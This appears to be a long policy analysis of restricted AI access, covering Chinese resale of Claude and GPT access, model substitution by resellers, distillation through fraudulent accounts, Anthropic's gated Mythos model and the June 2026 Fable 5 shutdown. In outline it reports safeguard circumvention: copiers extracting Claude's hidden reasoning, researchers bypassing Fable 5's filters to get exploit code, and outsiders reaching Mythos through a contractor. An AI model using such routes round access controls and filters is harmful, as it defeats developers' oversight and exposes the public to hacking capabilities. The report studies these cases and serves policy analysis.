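The researchers sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models to identify the model behind it. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this test, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's. On endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the method was right 96% of the time and wrongly failed genuine endpoints 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average.

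In four of the eleven failures, the answers matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, a swap that a seller trying to cheat customers would be unlikely to make. In two others, an endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model, and one of these services charged the full GPT-5 price. But both endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done much worse, so the substitute may have been a different model.

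Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through the three resellers. Qian cites this as evidence that resellers swap models. But all three endpoints passed the audit's identity test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which points to another cause. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or reduced to save money. The result was also unusually bad. When GPT-5-mini was bought from the same resellers, it and the official version were either both right or both wrong on 92% to 95% of the medical questions.

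Poor service of this kind lowers s, the share of seekers in the break-even test who obtain the restricted capability, because a person who pays for GPT-5 and gets a weaker model has not obtained it. Suppose that 60% of seekers find a seller, and that 13 in 24 of those get the model they paid for, as in the audit. Then s is about 33%, and the number of seekers would have to triple before the block backfired. Three services are too few to estimate a rate for the whole market.

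### Why resold access is cheap

Qian found that resold access is cheaper than the official product, although a block should make it more expensive, as prohibition tends to do with drugs. Developers charge for API use by the token, a fragment of text. Transfer stations usually charge about 1 yuan, or 14 US cents, for access that costs a dollar from Anthropic, and Qian puts typical discounts at 70% to 90%.

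| What the buyer gets | Reseller's price | Official price |
|---|---|---|
| Private Claude Pro account for a month, with a VPN (2025) | $27 | $20 |
| Claude Pro for a month through a reseller's website (2025) | $9 | $20 |
| One dollar's worth of Claude API use (2026) | about $0.14 | $1 |
| A million tokens of GPT-5 output, from the three audited services (December 2025) | $7.14, $10.00 or $10.90 | $10.00 |

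Differences between the products explain part of the puzzle. A private account on Anthropic's own site cost 35% more than the official price, as one would expect. The audited services mostly charged between 0.6 and 1.1 times the official rate. One of them also sold cheaper lines that it openly labelled as degraded, distilled or unstable, but Zhang and colleagues bought the line labelled as official. So the deepest discounts are probably for inferior products, although the audit did not include Claude and cannot confirm this for it.

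Sellers still have to make a profit at 14 cents. According to Qian, Chinese developers call the business "one fish, three meals" because a station can earn from the same customer in three ways.

Resellers profit first from cheap supply. Anthropic sells a $200 monthly subscription that allows far more use than $200 would buy through the API. If a subscription yielded $2,000 worth of use (an invented figure), a reseller could divide it among several customers and break even at 10% of the API price. Sellers also resell free trial credit, unused quotas and discounts meant for students or companies. Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, who found resellers using stolen credit cards and disputing legitimate charges. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from fraud.

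Sellers can also cheat by sending requests to a cheaper model or inflating the number of tokens a customer uses. Some of the extra usage is a side effect of moving customers between accounts, since each move loses stored context that Anthropic would otherwise bill at a much lower rate. A customer who pays 14 cents on the dollar but uses three times as many tokens ends up paying 42 cents, so an apparent discount of 86% is really 58%. In the audit, a service's price did not predict how accurate its models were, though with only 24 endpoints, the audit could have detected only a strong relationship.

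The last source of income is the customers' data. A station can keep every request and answer. Records of programming work are especially useful for training a model because they contain long tasks, real decisions and solutions that a person has checked. Several Chinese developers have said that these records are the real source of profit and that cheap access only serves to attract customers. Qian could not verify whether stations systematically sell the records or who buys them. Collections of Claude's reasoning of unclear origin circulate on Hugging Face, but cheap subscriptions and stolen cards could explain a large discount even without data sales.

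The break-even test does not account for the low resale price. It assumes that an open release would serve everyone who wants the model, but many students who pay a tenth of the official price would not pay the full price. Suppose that 100,000 people would buy at the official price and 400,000 at a tenth of it. If resellers reached 30% of the larger group, 120,000 people would have access, more than official sales alone would have served, even if the block had not increased demand. That would be a reason to oppose the block only if the cheap resale depended on the block.

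### How much resale would remain without the block

Most of the discounts don't depend on where the buyer lives. A reseller could split a subscription or use a stolen card for customers in any country. Willison describes the trade as mostly Chinese, so something about China must matter, but it may not be the access restrictions. Chinese buyers also face the Great Firewall and trouble with foreign payments, and Qian describes Chinese developers and universities as short of money.

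DeepSeek is a useful comparison because it is a Chinese company that sells its models openly at home, yet all three audited services resold them. Two charged 20% to 39% less than DeepSeek, and the third charged five times as much. A model evidently doesn't have to be blocked for resellers to list it, perhaps because customers like to reach every model through one account. The audit has no sales figures for individual models, so DeepSeek may be a negligible part of the trade.

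If Anthropic lifted its block, the buyers with the most reason to leave the resellers would be those who now pay $27 for a $20 account, and companies that need proper invoices and don't want a stranger reading their code. A student who pays 14 cents on the dollar would have little reason to switch. Qian reports that most Chinese users can get the low price, so much of the resale market would probably survive. But it would lose some honest customers and some of the income that keeps the suppliers in business.

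Transfer stations also hide their users, because Anthropic sees the station's address and not the user's. Qian warns that a terrorist could use one to hide among ordinary programmers, and that banning the account would not cut that person off for long, but reports no actual case. As with the gateway effect of the Instagram block, ordinary demand supports a tool that has other uses.

Resold access to Claude also competes with Chinese models. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) links the absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products to the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. American restrictions probably don't explain all of that growth, since China itself banned ChatGPT. Chinese developers have not won over the programmers who buy Claude from resellers, though judging by the audit, some customers have moved to Chinese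 models without knowing it.

### Copying Claude through its answers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly sought Claude's skill at programming, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which is useful for training another model, and write inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic said it had traced accounts to particular companies with high confidence, and in DeepSeek's case to individual researchers.

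According to Anthropic, the companies got access to Claude through resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. On 23 April the White House issued a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation through tens of thousands of such accounts. Qian describes the laboratories as a handful of customers in a much larger trade that operates in public, and thinks Anthropic and the White House both misread the market by treating the resellers as something a few Chinese laboratories set up to copy American models.

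A larger accusation followed in a letter from Anthropic to two US senators, dated 10 June. It said that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, as Freifeld reports in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The operators targeted Claude's software engineering skills and its ability to carry out long tasks unaided, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

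The campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but the average account made only about 26. A busy programmer might make as many, which helps explain why examining accounts one at a time reveals so little. The campaign took place after Anthropic had started its identity checks and at least seven months after the ownership rule. This timing doesn't show that the restrictions encouraged the copying, because Anthropic had improved its detection in the meantime and may have noticed a campaign it would once have missed.

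In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory that named six companies and described distillation as the core of their strategy. The agencies also said that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3.

Some of this is hard to reconcile with other evidence. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models from which DeepSeek took material for R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, before either existed, so they could have contributed only to later versions. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude also seem too few to have been the core of a strategy, given that MiniMax made almost 90 times as many. DeepSeek may have relied more on other American models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions too.

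### Replies to the accusations

Of the accused companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February report, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters's request for comment about the June letter. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China's government threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

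Several American technology companies defended Moonshot in a letter opposing a ban on open-weight models, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. They rejected the charge that Kimi was built on stolen material, arguing that every major laboratory trains models on other models' outputs and that the law should deal with misappropriation separately. OpenAI signed the letter a few days later. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports.

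US government officials made a similar distinction in July, saying they objected to large-scale, covert distillation but not to the technique itself. The Atlantic Council, another think tank, argues that what matters is how a company obtained the outputs and what it did with them, and recommends pursuing account fraud directly. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. From the Chinese side, Xiao warned in April, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, that raising barriers in the name of national security could stifle AI development everywhere.

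Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, because the accusations support its case for tighter chip controls and suggest that its rivals progressed by copying. It also holds most of the evidence. But its complaint about false accounts does not depend on how much the copying helped, since a company could break Anthropic's terms 28.8 million times and still build most of its model itself.

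### Withholding the reasoning

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI turned to controlling what their models reveal to all users. Modern models write out their reasoning before answering, and copiers want this text more than the answer. Xu (许) reports Anthropic's own measurements in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a programming test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries of it.

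Anthropic already encrypted Claude's reasoning, but copiers had found ways to make Claude print it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a safeguard against one of these methods. At first the safeguard applied only to accounts opened from 31 August, because most of the abuse came from new accounts. For the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts. Anthropic also added software that detects and blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, and it charges users for the blocked requests.

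Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, estimates that the measures cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this estimate refers to reasoning. In November, OpenAI reported that attempts to extract protected reasoning in its internal tests worked 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026).

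Both companies were measuring their own defences, and Anthropic can count only the copying it detects. Copiers can still get answers and summaries of the reasoning, and the summaries were enough for a score of 71.8%. Copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale calls much harder to stop than direct attacks.

The measures also burden honest customers. Some developers had to rewrite their software. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often shows the first signs that an automated process is going wrong. Xu reports that Anthropic says it also gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of business from distillers.

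### Whether the block helps or hinders copying

The block may help copiers by sending ordinary programmers to intermediaries who can record everything they send and receive. As a hypothetical example, 50,000 transfer-station customers making 50 requests each a day would produce 2.5 million exchanges daily, about four times the rate of the campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Because the requests would come from real work, Anthropic would find them harder to recognise as copying than one prompt repeated thousands of times. But this would help copiers only if the stations keep the records and find buyers among AI companies, which Qian could not confirm. If stations substitute other models for Claude as often as the audit suggests, buyers also could not be sure that the answers were Claude's.

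But selling a model more widely gives copiers more to work with. Anthropic found that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The Claude model that the US agencies connect with Kimi K3 was also one Anthropic had released to the general public.

Price would hardly deter copiers, whether they bought access officially or through a reseller. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case produced 2,000 tokens of output, the output would cost $576,000 at GPT-5's official price of $10 per million tokens, or about $81,000 at a reseller's 86% discount. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, so a large laboratory could afford even the official price. Resellers mainly help a laboratory disguise itself, which it would need to do even without the China block because Anthropic's terms forbid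 unauthorised distillation everywhere.

Ending the block would therefore leave the intermediaries with fewer records, but it would not give the laboratories a reason to stop using false accounts. It would also let Chinese companies open accounts in their own names, making them easier to trace if they broke the rules. These effects oppose each other, and no available figures show which is larger.

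Copying probably depends more on whether a model is on general sale than on whether its maker excludes China. Outsiders had few chances to collect answers from the gated Mythos Preview, but gating did not fully protect it. Anthropic told the senators that distilling its other models would help China reach Mythos's abilities sooner.

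## Claude Mythos Preview: a model offered only to chosen partners

Anthropic blocks China from using models that it sells in most other countries, but in April 2026 it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from nearly everyone. Mythos is therefore the best recent case for studying how restricted access affects demand. However, Anthropic announced the model and the restriction on the same day, so there is no demand from before the restriction to compare with.

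### Project Glasswing

The announcement came on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

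Anthropic said Mythos, working almost entirely without human guidance, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos could also write exploits, which are working attacks on flaws. One of its exploits combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

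Anthropic expected other developers to develop the same abilities soon, and wanted defenders to fix important software first. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try those safeguards on a weaker model first.

### Unauthorised use from the first day

Two weeks after Mythos was announced, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. The Next Web reports that the forum's members gather information about unreleased AI models. According to Fortune, the group got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates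 unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond one supplier's systems.

Access to the model leaked too quickly for months of frustrated demand to explain it. But the group's hobby was finding unreleased models, so they would presumably have been less interested in Mythos if anyone could buy it. They are the closest example in this case of people who wanted the model because it was restricted. If their account is true, they weren't attracted by its hacking ability.

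A handful of users is far from the break-even point. Suppose 50,000 people outside the programme would have used Mythos if Anthropic had released it, and ten gained access this way (both figures are invented). Then (1 + g) × s is 0.0002. The gate was less effective at letting the right people in. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that the hobbyists had the model before CISA, the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency.

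These are only the users the public knows about. In June, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported, citing one unnamed person, that US officials suspected a China-linked group had also gained access to Mythos. The source did not establish which group it was or how it got in, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their talks. This evidence is thin, but a state agency with access would have strong reasons to keep it secret. There is no confirmed case of anyone reselling Mythos Preview.

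### Ability, publicity and restriction

Nobody seems to have published figures on web searches for Mythos or on how many organisations asked for access. The remaining evidence is how governments and companies behaved, and most of it suggests that the model's ability drove demand.

The US government is the most telling example because it had reasons to avoid Anthropic. The Trump administration had tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes some officials phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while others worked to give more agencies access to Mythos. The second group wanted something that the first group's preferred suppliers apparently could not provide, which explains their effort better than resentment at a restriction does.

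In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to critical infrastructure. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), Chen cited what the models could do and did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Access to both models was restricted, so the statement can't show whether Chen would have worried less about an equally capable model sold openly. It seems more likely that Chen would have worried more.

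Restriction may have mattered more to Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. In the same week, 360 unveiled "China's version of Mythos" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*). 360 was offering a substitute, and its founder gave China's exclusion as a reason for building one. But Zhou spoke on 25 June, less than two weeks after Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, so the government's order may have prompted his remark more than Anthropic's own restrictions did. Anthropic would not have sold Mythos in China in any case. 360 also sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming its customers.

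Anthropic also publicised Mythos heavily. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company published a 244-page model card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model it was not selling. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that it also made a video. The Stimson Center attributes a "media frenzy" to the concerns that Anthropic cited. A developer can withhold a model without announcing it, so the announcement caused the frenzy at least as much as the restricted access did. Cottier's study of GPT-3 suggests that such publicity speeds up rivals, whatever the terms of release.

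GPT-5.5, a general model that OpenAI launched in the same month, is the best available comparison. AISI ranks both models' gains in cyber ability among the largest it has seen since it began testing in 2023. If Mythos Preview drew much more interest than GPT-5.5 among people who had read the same test results, restriction would be a plausible cause. No one appears to have made that comparison, and Mythos was also the stronger model, which could itself explain greater interest.

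### Was "too dangerous to release" marketing?

Three days after the announcement, the technology podcast All-In (2026) ran a segment on whether the decision was "serious or marketing stunt?" According to Shortform (2026), which summarises podcasts, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said existing models could already exploit similar flaws, and wondered whether the period of exclusive access mainly served Anthropic's corporate partners and its market position. David Sacks, a co-host and former White House AI adviser who had often criticised Anthropic, asked whether the warning was part of a "Chicken Little routine". But Sacks then called it "more on the real side", Fortune (2026) reports.

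Critics said much the same about GPT-2 in 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* draws the parallel but adds that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI then, had real evidence.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 public and company tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. In one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos, and others had relied on tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

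The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw is presumably easier than finding it. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked code library, and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in June security researchers judged the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to be on par with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios.

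So Anthropic had a real advance to be cautious about, especially in exploits. The warning could still have been marketing, since a true warning can also sell a product. But Palihapitiya's point about Anthropic's market position concerns the company's reputation and sales. If Mythos led more people to buy ordinary Claude subscriptions, Anthropic would benefit without giving anyone else the restricted ability.

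A second charge is that restricting access hid a shortage of computing power. Evans (2026) mentions many complaints in April that Anthropic lacked capacity. The restriction did keep the computing load small. According to All-In's notes, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $30 billion, so $100 million of free use, valued at list prices, equalled about 29 hours of customer spending.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered either charge directly, though it said it needed better safeguards before a wide release. Its later conduct fits this reason. On 9 June it put Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model, on general sale with such safeguards. But Anthropic could also have added computing capacity in the intervening two months, and Evans mentions infrastructure deals it had made for that purpose. A company that was only short of capacity could have raised its price until demand fell, without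 choosing customers by what they would do with the model. Most likely, safety was a real reason and the shortage made it easier to act on.

### OpenAI's gated cyber models

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version for cybersecurity, only to vetted researchers and organisations. Nature's *Too dangerous to release* reports that OpenAI soon followed it with GPT-5.5-Cyber and then Daybreak, a security product built on these models. OpenAI said it was "starting" with a limited release but did not make clear what would come next. Anthropic did not answer Nature's question about whether the public would eventually get models like Mythos.

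Helen Toner told Nature she expected Mythos to be "the first in a series rather than a one-off", and Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute also expected other developers to follow. As with GPT-2, other developers introduced similar restrictions soon after the first. A week is very little time to build and test a model, so Anthropic's example is very unlikely to be why GPT-5.4-Cyber was built, though it may have affected the timing or terms of its release.

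Mythos is a general-purpose model, so Anthropic also withheld it from programmers and scientists who had no interest in hacking. OpenAI restricted a specialised version and let its other customers keep using its general models, which should leave less unmet demand. A security team that Anthropic had not chosen could also apply to OpenAI. Gomes thinks permitted alternatives of this kind make informal channels less attractive. Just Security notes that both companies presented their programmes as the start of a broader effort.

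### Sacks's six-month forecast

In mid-May Sacks told Fox Business that models from China and other actors would have "advanced cyber capabilities within the next six months or so" (*Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*). He did not say there that China would match Mythos by November, though people often read the remark that way.

Others predicted later dates, though for slightly different targets. In April, forecasters at Sentinel gave an average date of 15 December 2026 for an open model with Mythos-level abilities, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. Morales reports that Elon Musk expected a Chinese model as good as Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027, while Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Z.ai thought it would come sooner.

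Chinese developers then moved faster than many people had expected. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model so close to the best American ones for at least another six months, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks called the release "concerning" because a Chinese model had topped a ranking of front-end coding for the first time. But neither reaction was about hacking ability. In AISI's tests that month, GLM-5.2 matched only models older than Mythos, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos had made.

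Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. Five months after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic's researchers found that it was skilled at building complete cyberattacks, which is enough to make Sacks's actual words correct. It is less certain that GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos. Epoch AI published its estimate of a six- to seven-month lag on 16 October. Counting back from that date gives mid-March to mid-April, a period that includes the Mythos announcement. If Epoch AI counted from GLM-5.3's release instead, the period is earlier and the model probably still fell short of Mythos.

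Five months is an ordinary lag for an open-weight model, but Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend. A rival that stayed on the trend, with the usual lag of four to seven months, would have matched Mythos 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027. If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos in 2026, something sped Z.ai up. Exclusion may have contributed, as may the general pace of AI research or the months in which Chinese developers could collect answers from Fable 5. But the seven-month estimate is uncertain. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, Mythos was only three months ahead. A rival on the trend could then have matched it as early as November 2026, and Z.ai's speed would need little explanation.

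### What defenders gained, and how access widened

Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations publicly recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos as capable as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. Cloudflare valued Mythos's ability to combine minor flaws into serious attacks, because this showed which minor flaws to fix first.

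Epoch AI cautions that the spike might reflect money as much as the model's skill. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use and OpenAI was spending too, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Defenders could also have found the same flaws with Mythos under an open release, so the restriction may not deserve credit for the discoveries. It did give defenders a period when most attackers lacked the model. That time was valuable because, as Just Security notes, users have long taken weeks or months to install a repair after its release. A repair released in May might not have reached many machines before the summer, and under an open release attackers would already have had Mythos by then. The Stimson Center opposes restriction as a lasting policy but concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

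Anthropic soon admitted more defenders, and in June it planned to expand the programme from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to a Reuters report cited in VPN Central's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions*. The new partners included organisations whose software supports hospitals, power, water and communications. If each partner carried the same small risk of a leak, the total risk would have risen almost fourfold. Anthropic told Reuters that it expected many other companies to reach the preview's level within 6 to 12 months, so a partner admitted in June had less time to use its head start than one admitted in April. Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept their access after the government's order in June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

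On 6 October Anthropic replaced the list of partners with three levels of access for which security professionals can apply. Members of Project Glasswing moved to Specialized Access. Individuals, including independent researchers, open-source maintainers and people who hunt bugs for rewards, can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Authorised attacks on a client's systems require Red Team Access. All three levels include newer versions of Mythos, with fewer blocks than ordinary customers face.

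## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic has never sold Mythos Preview to the general public, so that case reveals little about what people do when they lose a model they already use. Claude Fable 5 is a better test because customers in most countries could buy it for three days in June 2026, until a US government order led Anthropic to switch it off worldwide. If the critics are right about substitution, its users should have moved to rival models and stayed there.

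### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed on sale.

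*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with stricter safeguards. In over 99% of cases, a new filter stopped the technique that had prompted the order. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after 7 July they had to pay extra for it.

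OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, all of which the government had approved. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was complying because this seemed the quickest way to a broad release, and that such a process should not become the norm. GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, after further government testing.

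Formally, this was a request. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official said "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. The order against Anthropic, however, was binding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote of working with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

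### The government's reasons

The letter to Anthropic cited national security without giving details. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. A serious bypass could have given the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic was reserving for its partners.

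The administration wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use GPT-5.6, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous, because every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did not keep that ability from anyone, because foreigners could already get it from a model outside American control. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. The government also could not know on 12 June whether the same technique would work for more dangerous tasks, and a short pause to find out is easier to defend than a lasting ban.

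The order's legal basis was weaker. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet it barred foreigners of every nationality. Fable 5's users receive its answers but never its weights or code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. The Commerce Department could argue that access amounts to export because it allows distillation. But the essay notes that the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled software, even though experts can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it.

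### Open-weight models before and after 12 June

The best-known evidence of substitution comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, according to a Hürriyet Daily News article on the restrictions and growing interest in Chinese open-weight models.

Most or all of that fall happened before the order. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) sorts OpenRouter's traffic by developer, which lets readers follow the shares week by week.

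| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable 5) | 19.1% | 33.0% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 (launch and order) | 20.7% | 32.3% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 29.7% | 4.7% | 62.5% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 29.4% | 6.7% | 59.1% |

The three American companies already had a 33.0% share in the week before Fable 5 came out, by one blogger's rough counts. Those counts cover 24 to 32 trillion tokens a week, while Digital Today cites an OpenRouter total of 47.1 trillion for the week ending 15 June, so the close match with the newspaper's 33% may be partly luck. But Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, also found that open-weight models were well ahead on OpenRouter before the order, with 69.1% of the traffic.

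Price is a likely reason for the earlier shift. At Vercel, a company that runs a similar routing service, the average price per token rose almost 20% in May. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) shows that open-weight models grew from 11% of its tokens in April to 29% in June. These models accounted for less than 4% of spending, so customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models, on average. Much of the shift was therefore in cheap, high-volume work that few people would have used Fable 5 for anyway.

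The American share fell by another 2.9 points in the two weeks after the order. Even if the order caused all of this, the effect was small compared with the 22 points lost since January. Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 points, but from a peak that Fable 5's launch had created. Its traffic was 5.63 trillion tokens in the last week of June, down 5% from launch week but about a fifth higher than in the week before the launch. OpenAI's share rose from 2.9% to 4.5%, so some of Anthropic's customers may have moved to another closed American model.

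GLM-5.2 clearly gained the most, and *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that it took most of what Anthropic lost. But the daily figures suggest that the new model's release contributed more to that gain than the order did. Z.ai already had an open-weight model, GLM-5.1, but its traffic fell from about 63 billion tokens a day in early June to 50 billion on the Monday after Fable 5 went offline. Traffic to Z.ai's models jumped to 262 billion tokens on Tuesday 16 June, when the company announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion the next day. The four other Chinese developers in the table lost 8.5 points between the second and fourth weeks, so GLM-5.2 may have taken more users from them than from Anthropic.

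Such a jump is normal for a new open-weight model. Tunguz says developers test each new release on a large scale, and total use then settles at a higher level. GLM-5.2 was also cheap, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* ranks it second to Claude Opus 4.8 on three tests of long programming tasks. Opus 4.8 remained available throughout, so people who lost Fable 5 could still get a better programming model than GLM-5.2 without leaving Anthropic.

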